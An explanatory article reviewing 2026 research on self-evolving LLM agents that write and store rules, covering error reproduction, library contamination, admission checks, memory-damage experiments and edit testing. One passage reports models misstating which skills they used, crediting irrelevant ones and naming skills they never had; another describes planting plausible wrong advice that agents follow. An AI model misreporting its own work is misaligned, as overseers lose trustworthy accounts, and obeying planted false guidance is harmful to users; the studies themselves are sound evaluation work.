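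An experiment in *Honest Lying* (2026) shows how often difficulty can be the real cause. An agent running on GPT-3.5 had got stuck on 16 ALFWorld tasks while using its memory of earlier attempts. After the memory was wiped, the agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, having previously needed seven and eight attempts. It still failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts.

Chance may also contribute to the gap. A parent and its descendant are often similar, so the agent may retrieve both for the same tasks. If it retrieves both for three tasks and two of those fail by chance, both get a flag.

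The number of parents also matters. If 35% of all rules carry a flag by chance and a new rule has ten parents, the probability that at least one parent is flagged is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%. Rules without a flagged parent would then be rare and come mostly from the first rounds, when the library was nearly empty, so differences between early and late rules could be mistaken for inheritance.

Wang and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't establish causation. They also tested useful and false rules directly on AppWorld, but didn't track what happened to those rules in later distillation. A more convincing experiment would start with identical libraries, plant a false rule in half of them, delete it after a few rounds, and count how often the agents in each group wrote it afterwards. Until then, reproduction is a plausible mechanism with some suggestive evidence, and nobody knows how common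 it is.

### A model as gatekeeper

The researchers also tried to lower η directly by having GPT-5.5 assess each new rule before it could enter the library of a Qwen agent on WebShop. The success rate of the agent that stored only rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, still below the 50.7% that Qwen achieved in the main experiment by storing only its runs.

The researchers then gave the approved rules to the agent that writes temporary guidance, as a fixed extra layer of memory, and its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Reproduction can't explain this drop, since the extra layer never changed and the agent stored no new rules. The approved rules may have included false ones, conflicted with the temporary guidance or taken up room in the prompt. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for either comparison, and with 100 held-out tasks a difference of several points can arise by chance. Still,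 the 12-point drop is a reason to test approved rules in the agent that will use them, because a rule that helps one design may hinder another.

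## A skill library that first helped and then hurt

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Tencent with an agent that added every rule it wrote to its library. The agent improved for a few rounds and then got worse, and deleting the harmful rules recovered only part of the loss. The researchers conclude that such damage is "structurally irreversible", so a system has to test each rule before the agent uses it.

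### Five rounds without a filter

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task contains an instruction, a container to work in, a program that checks the result, and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

Shang and colleagues used 50 of the tasks for learning, 14 for testing new rules and 25 for a final test. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted each learning task three times. The model, Hy3, then wrote new rules from that round's runs, with the existing library in its prompt. Each rule, which the paper calls a skill, has a name, a condition for applying it, and some advice. The unfiltered agent had all the skills in its prompt on every run.

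| Round | Rules | Success | Medium tasks solved (of 31) | Hard tasks solved (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 46% | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 20 | 9 |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 17 | 6 |

The starting library had three general rules that the researchers wrote by hand. The last two columns convert the paper's percentages into tasks, and they don't quite match the totals. Adding the two easy tasks, which the agent solved in all five rounds, gives 31 solved tasks (62%) in round 2 and 30 (60%) in round 3. The paper reports those percentages the other way round, so the peak may have come at 68 rules rather than 105.

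Shang and colleagues call the peak a phase transition. The agent solved three fewer medium tasks and three fewer hard ones in round 5 than in round 2, although they say that the decline hit the hard tasks in particular. Even at its worst, the unfiltered library was slightly better than the three starting rules.

The decline was six tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that their 95% confidence intervals, which are about 30 points wide, overlap. If the agent failed six tasks it had previously solved and solved no new ones, chance would produce a result this lopsided only about 3% of the time. If it failed ten and solved four new ones, chance would do so 18% of the time. The paper doesn't report which tasks changed.

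Shang and colleagues rely instead on the shape of the curve, which they say could not arise by chance with 50 tasks. If the agent's true success rate never changed and the five results came in random order, this shape would appear about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders rise to a peak and then fall. The results also depend on each other. A single bad batch of rules in round 4 would lower the scores of both later rounds, and the paper reports only one sequence of five rounds for the unfiltered library.

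The rules came from the same 50 tasks, which should make all the success rates too high. But this overlap doesn't explain a fall, because the agent got worse at tasks its library had already covered.

Other evidence on unfiltered libraries is mixed. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports that incorrect early rules did lasting harm on later tasks, and that small, well-revised libraries worked better than collections of isolated entries. But Shang and colleagues cite a score of 68.9% for Agentic Context Engineering on all 89 tasks, after ten rounds with a stronger model. That system also adds rules without testing them, so a long run without a filter doesn't always end badly. A repeat of the experiment could now use version 4.0 of the benchmark, in which the Terminal-Bench team corrected tasks, recalibrated time and memory limits, and removed tasks that had become too easy.

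### Three levels of harm

Shang and colleagues define harm by comparing success with and without a rule. If M is the current library and R the success rate, adding a set of rules A produces a gain of

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M)

*Individual contamination* means that a single rule has a negative gain: g({s}) < 0.

*Combinatorial contamination* occurs when two rules are harmless separately but harmful together, that is, g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0. For example, one rule might advise saving results in a temporary folder, and another might advise deleting temporary folders before finishing. An agent that follows both deletes its own results. Testing each rule separately would not reveal the problem.

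*Systemic contamination* is a pattern in the results for the whole library, in which success increases until the library reaches a critical size k\*, then decreases. The researchers attribute this pattern to the other two kinds of harm.

Under these definitions, even a correct rule would have a negative gain, and so count as harmful, if it merely made the prompt longer and distracted the agent. The measurements therefore can't distinguish bad content from too much content, although the word "contamination" suggests bad content.

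### Deleting the harmful rules

After round 5, the researchers removed eight rules that they had identified as harmful. They then also removed the rules descended from those eight.

| Library | Success |
|---|---|
| Round 3 | 62.3% |
| Round 5 | 50.0% |
| Round 5 without the 8 harmful rules | 51.7% |
| Round 5 without the 8 rules and their descendants | 56.7% |

Removing the eight rules recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points the agent had lost. Removing their descendants recovered another 5.0, leaving 5.6 points unrecovered. Shang and colleagues attribute the second gain to error reproduction, since the model that wrote the later rules had the harmful ones in its prompt.

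Their example concerns Git, a program that tracks versions of a project. In round 3, the model wrote a rule about resolving conflicts between two versions. In round 4, it based two more rules on that one, one for merging versions and one for moving changes from one version to another. When the researchers deleted the original rule, the other two stayed in the library, and the agent still failed 4 of the 7 Git tasks in the final test set.

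With only the three starting rules, the agent failed 68% of all 25 final test tasks. At that rate it would fail about 4.8 of the seven Git tasks, so four failures is no worse than we would expect if the two derived rules did nothing. Git tasks may be easier than the others, but the paper doesn't give the agent's results on these seven without the derived rules.

The smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software tasks and found that a success rate based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. Shang and colleagues reduced this variation by making three attempts per task, but they had only 50 tasks. If each attempt were a coin toss, the standard error of a success rate over 150 attempts would be about 4 points. It would be lower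 if the agent nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others. A recovery of 1.7 points is therefore hard to tell from no recovery. No whole number of successes in 150 attempts gives 62.3% or 51.7%, so the researchers may have excluded some attempts.

### Can the damage be undone?

Deleting a harmful rule with all its descendants can recover less than deleting the rule alone, because some descendants may be useful. Chae and colleagues likewise found that most conclusions derived from a false fact were still right. Suppose one flawed descendant lowers the agent's score by 2 points and nine sound ones raise it by half a point each. Deleting all ten would recover 2 points and lose 4.5. This contradicts Shang and colleagues' argument that deleting all the descendants too always recovers more, provided that at least one inherited the flaw.

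They also argue that nobody can remove whole lineages in practice, because existing libraries don't record which rules were in the prompt when the model wrote a new one. But a system can start recording this for future rules. With such records, MEMOREPAIR, Zhao and colleagues' method, restored 45.1% of the items it considered for repair on a tool-use benchmark after a source had been corrected, compared with 22.4% after a deletion. Correcting a bad rule may therefore save more of the work based on it than deleting the rule would.

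Wang and colleagues also point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a system can delete the descendants too, and that "the remaining influence need not be irreversible".

In the Tencent experiment, full recovery would be simple. The unfiltered library only grew, so all 105 rules from round 3 were still there in round 5. Deleting the 74 rules added in rounds 4 and 5 would restore the round-3 library exactly. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the agent should again succeed about as often as it did in round 3. This requires a date on each rule or a saved copy of the library, and somebody has to notice when the decline began. Any good rules among the 74 would be lost.

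The same reasoning makes the result of the full clean-up puzzling. The paper defines a rule's descendants as all rules the model later wrote with that rule in its prompt. Since the model had the whole library in its prompt, every rule from rounds 4 and 5 was a descendant of every rule from round 3. If the earliest of the eight harmful rules came from round 3, deleting the eight and all their descendants would leave the round-3 library without its harmful rules. If one of the eight came from round 1, at most 34 rules would remain. The researchers may have used a narrower definition, as they seem to in the Git example, where they count only two descendants. The paper doesn't report how many rules were left.

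Some consequences of a bad memory are irreversible, but they lie outside the library. *MemTX* gives the example of an agent that pays a refund because of a false belief about who is eligible. The system can withdraw the belief and everything derived from it, but it can only record the refund as irreversible.

### What could explain the remaining loss

Shang and colleagues describe the last 5.6 points as beyond the reach of any later clean-up. There are several more ordinary explanations.

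Part of the apparent loss may be due to chance, because the researchers measured it from the best of five rounds, and the best result in a series is usually partly luck. If the round-3 library scored 58% on a second test, there would be almost no loss left to explain. This check would take only 150 runs.

The remaining library may also have contained harmful rules that nobody had identified, or pairs of rules that conflicted, and tracing the descendants of eight known rules would not find either. The clean-up may also have removed useful rules.

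Finally, the library may simply have been too large. In Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, an agent looked up economic data on official websites with the help of 50 rules, each based on a run that had found the correct answer. These are the success rates on 360 tasks:

| Rules in the prompt | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1% |
| Five most relevant | 28.3% |
| Five at random | 24.4% |
| All 50 | 11.4% |

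Even on tasks that matched a rule in the library, success fell from 44.0% with no rules to 18.0% with all 50. So a library can do serious harm even if every rule comes from a verified success. Deleting rules could therefore help by shortening the prompt, whether or not the deleted rules were bad. To exclude this explanation, Shang and colleagues would have had to delete the same number of rules at random and compare the results.

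Growth does less harm when the agent loads only a few rules at a time. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents make 50 or 100 attempts at the same machine-learning task. For each attempt, a model selected rules from an unpruned library, which grew to 312 rules in one setting. Agents still performed 2.1% better on average than without rules. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found almost no difference between giving agents only the rules for their task and giving them access to the whole accumulated library. In *Skill-Use* (2026), agents became worse at choosing the right rule when the library grew from one rule to ten, but little changed between ten and 30. In most of the failures, the agent used no rule at all.

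Similar rules are especially hard to choose between. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a model always chose correctly from 20 clearly different rules. When the researchers replaced some of them with rules similar to the others, keeping the total at 20, accuracy dropped by 18% to 30%. A library written over five passes through the same 50 tasks may well contain many near-duplicates.

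Crowding alone can't explain the results of the Tencent experiment, because success rose while the library grew from 35 rules to about 100. The average run also used fewer tokens in round 5 (1.19 million) than in round 3 (1.30 million), although the prompt contained 74 more rules by then. The agent must have taken fewer steps or written less at each step, perhaps because it gave up sooner, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

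### Checking rules before the agent sees them

To keep harmful rules out, Shang and colleagues designed an admission procedure called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. The system stores each new rule where the agent can't see it and adds it to the prompt only if it passes four checks.

1. A program checks the format, such as whether the rule has a name and a condition for its use.
2. In a replay test, the agent attempts the 14 testing tasks with and without the rule. The rule passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
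3. A model reads the rule once and looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing rules.
4. The system tests the surviving rules together. It adds them one at a time and keeps a rule only if it raises the average success rate over three replays.

The replay test accepts ties because a rule that makes no difference alone may help when combined with others, and because a comparison on 14 tasks is noisy, as the worked audit shows later. The system also keeps rejected rules out of the prompt the model uses to write new ones.

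With this procedure, success on the 50 learning tasks rose every round, from 52% to 58%, 62%, 68% and 72%. The library grew from 5 rules to 37. A steady rise over five rounds is harder to attribute to chance than a rise and fall, because only one of the 120 possible orders of five results rises every round.

The researchers then repeated the experiment without each check in turn. These are the results after round 5:

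| Check removed | Success | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37 |
| Format | 70% | 37 |
| Replay test | 62% | 45 |
| Review by a model | 68% | 40 |
| Joint selection | 64% | 58 |

The replay test made the largest difference, ten points (five tasks). The format check made a difference of only one task, which could easily be chance. Shang and colleagues say that the checks catch largely different rules, but they don't report how many rules each check rejected or how much those rejections overlapped.

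They consider the eight-point drop without joint selection their clearest evidence that harmless rules can conflict. Weak rules could also explain the drop. A useless rule, or a slightly harmful one with some luck, can pass the replay test, whereas joint selection requires an improvement and so removes weak rules as well as conflicting ones.

The table also shows that size alone doesn't determine success. The library of 58 rules did better than the one with 45, but only by one task. A more direct test would compare the 37 admitted rules with 37 rules drawn at random from the unfiltered library.

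The agent gained less on tasks it had not learned from. It solved 11 of the 25 final test tasks with the 37 rules and 8 with the starting rules, a gain of 12 percentage points, compared with 26 on the learning tasks. The researchers also gave the 37 rules to four other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each solved two to four more tasks than with the starting rules. These consistent gains are encouraging, although all five models used the same rules on the same 25 tasks.

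The paper gives no overall result for the unfiltered library on these 25 tasks, so we don't know whether performance with it also rose and then fell on new tasks, or how much of the gain on those tasks depended on filtering.

The one direct comparison on new tasks comes from InterCode NL2Bash, where an agent turns an instruction into a single command. Success on 200 tasks was 57.5% with the starting rules, 65.5% with the unfiltered library from round 5, and 69.0% with the filtered one. The unfiltered library, which had supposedly collapsed, still achieved about 70% of the filtered library's gain. Shang and colleagues suggest that short tasks involve few rules and leave less room for errors to build up. If so, the harm depends on the kind of task, and a library that has become worse for one kind can still be worth keeping for another.

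Filtering also takes more computation than the paper suggests. Shang and colleagues say that the format check and the replay test need no calls to a language model. That is true of the format check, but the replay test runs the agent, which is a language model. The unfiltered agent wrote about 35 new rules per round. Testing 35 rules once on each of 14 tasks takes 490 runs. Joint selection can take another 588, because the researchers count up to 14 combinations, each replayed three times on each task. The learning round itself takes only 150 runs.

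At about 0.8 million tokens per run, the tests for one round could use some 860 million tokens. By round 5, a run with the filtered library used about 0.25 million fewer tokens than one with the unfiltered library, so it would take roughly 3,500 runs to save as many tokens as one round of tests uses. That is a modest number of runs for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a week, even before counting the extra successes. For one that handles a few dozen a month, testing fewer rules and keeping dated copies of the library would use fewer tokens.

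Testing rules first is also more common than the paper implies when it says that existing systems admit whatever the model writes. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists systems that use code tests, a second model or a human reviewer to check a rule before storing it.

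## Agents that ignore their own lessons

A false rule can spread only if the agent acts on it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on their stored experience by damaging the memories of four systems and measuring how much their success rates changed.

The systems give agents different material. ExpeL puts rules and similar successful trajectories in the prompt. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a short memory of heuristics, templates and code fragments, and adds the three most similar past questions with their answers. G-Memory gives a team of agents trajectories and rules, while ReasoningBank supplies only rules. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine benchmarks.

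### How the researchers damaged the memories

| Damage | To trajectories | To rules |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the content, keep the heading | Delete the content, keep the heading |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error markers |
| Irrelevant | Substitute runs of unrelated tasks | Substitute general statements |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute meaningless symbols |

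One rule for answering questions from Wikipedia advised the agent to look up a person's exact name if the search results conflicted. The irrelevant version was "Literature contains various genres and styles." The corrupted version replaced a few words with error markers, but the advice was still easy to follow. An agent that does as well with the corrupted rule as with the original may have understood it, so the irrelevant and filler versions are better tests of whether agents ignore their rules.

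### Trajectories mattered more than rules

The clearest figures come from G-Memory on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-235B as the model:

| Memory | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.4% | 105 |
| Agents' own trajectories emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Reference trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
| Rules replaced with filler | 77.6% | 104 |

With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own trajectories lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, but damaging the rules made little difference and sometimes improved the result. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with intact rules and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones, a range that chance could easily produce.

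The largest gaps exaggerate the contrast between trajectories and rules, because a shuffled or irrelevant trajectory shows the agent a wrong way to act, which filler doesn't do. Emptying the trajectories is a fairer comparison with filler rules. With empty trajectories, the agent solved nine fewer tasks rather than 41 fewer, but with filler rules it solved only one fewer.

Trajectories might have drawn attention away from the rules, so ReasoningBank, which has none in its prompt, provides a clearer test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the rules lowered success in all four groups of WebArena tasks, but corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless rules did almost as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen models. They suggest that the presence of a block of text, or its style, may help, but they don't establish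 why. With 106 to 187 tasks per group, differences of a few points can arise by chance.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the rules, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without rules but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, the agent got distracted from the user's goal in 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website. In the rest, it relied on wrong assumptions about a page or jumped to a conclusion.

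These failures fit poorly with the claim that agents ignore their rules. In one example, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. A stored rule advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited that rule, skipped the details and answered $2,126.32, so it did use the rule's content.

The paper counts that answer as a failure and the answer given without rules, $365.42, as a success. But another example in the paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it can't be the one cancelled in 2022. A model judged the outcomes in this part of the study, and judging errors like this tend to hide real differences between good and damaged rules.

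The second proposed cause is a bias in how models process long prompts. The researchers tested Qwen3 models running ExpeL, using gradients to measure how sensitive the output was to each part of the prompt. The rules had little influence, past trajectories had a moderate amount, and the current run dominated in the later layers. But the researchers measured this just before the agent's final action, when the record of the current run is longest. A rule that determined the agent's first step could have changed the whole run and still shown little influence at that point.

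Finally, a model may already know enough to do the task. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with intact memory. Across all seven kinds of damage to that memory, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. On these questions, damaging the trajectories had as little effect as damaging the rules.

The difference between trajectories and rules was also smaller on other knowledge tests. Rules and trajectories had similar effects on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on physics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Damaged trajectories did less harm on FEVER, where the agent checks claims against Wikipedia.

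### What follows if agents ignore their rules

If an agent ignores the rule about the date filter, it exports the report as it would have without the rule. The error doesn't spread, because the trajectory contains no needless step for a later rule to copy. A lineage record would still list the rule as a parent, because it was in the prompt, so counts of descendants can overstate how far an error has spread. Trajectories are more likely than rules to spread errors, since agents depend on them more and, as Xiong and colleagues found, imitate the outputs stored in them.

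The same finding undermines a common argument for trusting a library, that the agent's success rate rose after it began using the library. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which the names and descriptions of skills in the prompt improve performance on every task, although the skills' full instructions are useless. Testing the agent with and without the library would show a real gain and justify keeping the library on, but it would not show whether the instructions were true.

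Ordinary variation between runs can also look like an effect of memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) compared each run with memory to four runs of the same task without it. In 71 cases, the run with memory succeeded where all four others had failed, but the agent had used the memory beneficially in only six of them. In 87 cases, the run with memory failed where all four others had succeeded, and only one involved harmful use of the memory. On average, adding memory changed about as many results in each direction as repeating the runs without it did.

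### When false content does matter

*More Memory, Worse Agents* includes a small experiment that points the other way. Before the test, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules for AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Both rules in a pair applied to the same situation, but one gave a correct procedure and the other an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues then had Qwen3-Coder-Next attempt the same 30 randomly chosen tasks under three conditions:

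| Rules in the prompt | Success | Tasks solved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 7 |
| Correct | 40% | 12 |
| False | 20% | 6 |

Both sets of rules added text to the prompt, so the 20-point gap between them is evidence that the content mattered. But the gap is only six tasks, the same as the decline in the Tencent experiment, and chance is again hard to rule out because the paper doesn't report results for individual tasks.

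The agent completed only about one task fewer with the false rules than with no rules, so this experiment is better evidence that correct rules help than that false ones harm. The experiment also didn't test filler text in place of the rules, so the false rules may have had almost no effect, or the benefit of having some text in the prompt may have offset the harm from their content.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) provide stronger evidence of harm in *The Compliance Trap*. They wrote helpful advice and wrong advice of the same length and structure for 77 WebArena tasks. The wrong advice referred to real buttons and links, so an agent that followed it would complete a plausible but incorrect sequence of steps. All five models did worse when the wrong advice was in view at every step. Success fell by 20.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Advice written for a different task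 on the same website changed success by no more than 3 points.

The researchers chose these 77 tasks because advice changed the outcome for at least one of two Qwen models, so the average effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. However, they did not use Gemini to choose the tasks, and it still did much worse.

### How both findings can hold

The two groups of experiments damaged rules in different ways, and an agent can disregard nonsense but still obey a specific false instruction. Zhao and colleagues mostly removed the instructions, leaving symbols, general statements or an empty heading. Chen and colleagues replaced good instructions with bad ones that the agent could carry out. Their agents followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases, according to a model that compared the actions with and without the advice.

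This would also explain why self-written rules often have little effect, since many give only general advice. When Chen and colleagues used advice that the system had generated from its own runs on 684 WebArena tasks, average success fell by 1.9 points for one model and rose by 1.7 for another. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that more useful skills named a concrete failure and a remedy, such as calculating values in advance if a program won't evaluate spreadsheet formulas. Less useful ones gave advice like "resolve the contract before coding". These comparisons support the explanation but don't rule out others. A direct test would compare vague and specific versions of the same true and false rules on the same tasks.

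*SkillCenter* (2026) tested differences between tasks more directly. Skills that the system found by keyword never outperformed irrelevant text of the same length. When researchers then supplied the right skill for each task, it made a decisive difference only if the model lacked the necessary knowledge, such as a convention documented nowhere else. AppWorld may resemble this case, because an agent can't know from training how every simulated app behaves. HotpotQA is closer to the opposite case, because it draws on Wikipedia.

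The choice of model also matters, but not simply because larger models read their rules more carefully. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and all were more sensitive to damaged trajectories than to damaged rules. In the experiment with wrong advice, the five models complied about equally often, but complying lowered performance by anywhere from 2.1 to 25.5 points. Models that did well without advice had more successes to lose. The AppWorld rules also came from a stronger model than the one that used them, whereas ExpeL's agents wrote their own. Nobody has repeated the AppWorld test with self-written rules to see how much this matters.

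Retrieval may explain part of the difference, since the AppWorld rules were written for particular situations and a similarity search often returns something less suitable. Timing also matters, since wrong advice did significantly more harm with Qwen3.5-27B when it was visible at every step than when it appeared only at the first.

*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, let agents request stored experience whenever they wanted it. With ReasoningBank, agents scored 1.7 to 5.2 points higher when they received real rules than when the same requests returned nothing. Across ReasoningBank and G-Memory, supplying experience at random moments was worse than returning nothing in 10 of 12 comparisons. So the content of rules can help agents that choose when to read them. GPT-5.2 almost never requested experience,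 which limits how much a library can help or harm such a model.

Training can make an agent depend on its memory. The agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) had learned to save notes before the system cleared their prompt. Blanking those notes cut success by 14.1 points, and substituting notes of similar length from another task cut it by 11.5. The notes were for finishing the current task, so agents may still pay less attention to general rules. But the result suggests that future agents may not ignore what they store.

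### Comparing a rule with filler

An auditor who only switches a rule on and off can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of extra text. A third condition, with filler of the same length, makes the separation possible. Here are two invented results for the rule about the date filter:

| Prompt | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70% | 70% |
| Filler of equal length | 75% | 66% |
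| The rule | 76% | 70% |

In case A, the rule appears to add 6 points, but filler accounts for 5 of them. In case B, the rule appears useless because the longer prompt does enough harm to cancel the 4 points its content adds. A shorter version might be worth keeping. Detecting a 1-point difference in real data would take far more runs than most audits can include.

Filler used as a control should resemble the rule it replaces. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used instructions for setting up an office-supply station as controls for data-science skills. The instructions had similar headings, steps and examples to the skills, and their length was within 1% of the skills' length. For example, the control for a 725-token skill had 721 tokens.

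The subject of the filler also matters. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) compared a news-style skill with general advice on news writing that contained none of the specific rules under test. One form that the skill's rules covered still appeared in 15 of 43 news briefs with the general advice and in only one without it. Filler about an unrelated activity is therefore the right control for testing whether the content matters at all. General advice about the same activity tests only whether the specific rules add anything to that advice.

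Asking an agent whether it used a rule can't replace these comparisons, because its answer may be wrong. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models about their use of skills after they had given an answer, and compared their claims with the effect of removing the skill. Models sometimes failed to credit skills that their answers depended on, or credited skills that had made no difference. Teams of agents that had been given no skills still named some.

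A rule that outperforms filler can still be partly false. "Set the date filter on the Orders page before exporting a report" may help because it reminds the agent that the site has an export function. An auditor could test the claim about the filter by comparing the rule with a version that mentions exporting but not the filter. *StateWise* (2026) applied this principle to 150 cases by changing only one memory record in each. Correcting the false record worked much better than deleting it. Deletion reduced unsafe actions but did little to restore task completion, because the agent still lacked the information it needed.

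## Testing changes to a library and retiring bad rules

A rule that outperforms filler text today may do harm later if the agent rewrites it, other rules are added to the library, or the website changes. An admission check like the one in the Tencent experiment can't test for all of these changes in advance, so some systems keep testing their rules as the library changes.

### Accepting an edit only if nothing breaks

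In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) test every change to a library. In their main benchmark, MedAgentBench, an agent looks up patient records and enters orders through a standard interface for health data. After each batch of 48 tasks, the system goes through four steps.

1. A model labels each failure with its cause. The label has to point to a remedy, so "date filter omitted" is acceptable and "wrong answer" is not.
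2. The system groups the failures by label, and a model proposes up to four edits, starting with the largest group. Each edit adds, changes or removes one rule.
3. The agent attempts up to 36 tasks from earlier batches, once with the current library and once with each edited version. It had previously failed half of these tasks and solved the other half.
4. The system accepts the best edit that meets two conditions, or none.

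Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and R the number of previously solved tasks that it now fails. With the subscript 0 for the current library and c for the edited one, the conditions are

(F_c − F₀) − (R_c − R₀) > 0 and R_c ≤ R₀

Suppose the current library gives F₀ = 3 and R₀ = 2. An edit with F = 7 and R = 2 has a net gain of 4 over the current library, and the system can accept it. An edit with F = 10 and R = 3 has a net gain of 6, but the system rejects it because one more previously solved task fails.

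Running the current library again matters because some failures are bad luck. An agent that solves a fifth of its failed tasks on a second attempt would appear to fix three or four out of 18 without any edit to the library.

These are the results with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No rules | 40.6% |
| One edit per batch, accepted without a test | 40.1% |
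| Four edits per batch, accepted without a test | 63.5% |
| Edits tested, then one picked at random | 67.2% |
| Edits tested, new failures allowed | 81.8% |
| Full GRASP | 88.8% |

Four other models gained between 17.2 and 40.3 points. Results were more mixed on a second version of the benchmark, where GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% with the rules and 70.5% without them. Outside medicine, GRASP raised success on ALFWorld from 23.3% to 51.7% but made almost no difference on open-ended operating-system tasks.

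Moll and colleagues also added the same test to five other systems, including ExpeL. All five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar kinds of task, but not on new kinds. GRASP's rules raised success on new kinds of task from 8.7% to 56.3%. The researchers credit its small library, which averages about five rules, and its ability to change and remove rules. Editing explains only part of the difference, at least on familiar tasks. GRASP still scored 80.2% on those when it could only add rules, compared with 69.4% for the best of the other systems with the test.

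A useless edit can still get through by luck. Suppose the agent solves 20% of the previously failed tasks and fails 20% of the previously solved ones, whatever its library contains. A useless edit then meets both conditions about 38% of the time, and the system tries up to four edits per batch. The date filter would be less likely to enter this library than SkillCAT's, where it had an 80% chance of passing.

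GRASP can also miss rare damage. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks the agent used to solve, GRASP's 18-task test has a 40% chance of including none of them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a more targeted test, which tries each lesson on boundary cases as well as on the tasks it is meant for. Many lessons helped with nearly identical tasks but hurt performance on boundary cases, and broad, vague lessons did the most harm.

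GRASP tests an edit on tasks outside the batch that prompted it, but those tasks come from the same development set as the older rules, and the agent goes through that set five times. (The final results come from tasks that the system never used for learning.) The test also doesn't measure how the rules perform in other environments. The MedAgentBench rules lowered success from 51.5% to 47.2% on a different health-record benchmark with another format for tool calls.

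Testing takes roughly 170 runs for every batch of 48 tasks, and somebody has to supply the correct answers.

### Checking revisions against past runs

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule explicit conditions of use and a checklist of what a run should contain if the agent follows the rule. A program compares the checklist with the recorded actions and observations. It ignores the agent's reasoning, so planning a step doesn't count as doing it. A run passes if it meets at least 70% of the items, weighted by importance, and violates no mandatory item.

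The system then looks for runs where the checklist result doesn't match the task outcome. A checklist may be too loose if a run passes it but the task fails, or too strict if a run fails it but the task succeeds. In one case, a rule required the agent to keep count of the objects it had to collect. A run that found only one of two objects passed the check, so the system added a counter for distinct objects.

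A model proposes each revision, and the system scores the stored runs with both the old and the new checklist. The new one must be no worse on three measures:

- the share of runs on which the checklist and the outcome disagree
- the share of successful runs that the checklist rejects
- balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects

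This check only tests whether the checklist fits old outcomes. No agent attempts a task, so it can't show whether an agent does better after reading the revised rule. A false rule can therefore do very well. For example, the agent set the date filter in all four November exports, and all four succeeded, so a checklist that requires the filter matches the record perfectly.

A revision can also be "no worse" than the original and still be bad. The checklist for a rule against repeated actions originally flagged any two identical actions in a row. An accepted revision raised the threshold to three, but the checklist still rejected two thirds of the successful runs on record. The agent can retrieve a new rule as soon as the model has written it, so new rules get no such check before use.

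Skill-V reached 95.3% on ALFWorld and 85.9% on WebShop, but it trains the model's weights while changing the library. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues froze the trained model and swapped libraries. On ALFWorld, the model scored 78.6% without rules, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The changes to the library therefore added about six points, perhaps slightly fewer, since the model had trained alongside the final library.

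Without the check, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and 9 of the 46 made at least one measure worse. Its success rate was 75.0%, 20 points lower than with the check. The researchers attribute this difference to the check, but they report one figure per version with no measure of spread. A version with a fixed library scored 73.4%, below the 77.6% they list for similar training with no library, so some of these gaps may reflect luck in training.

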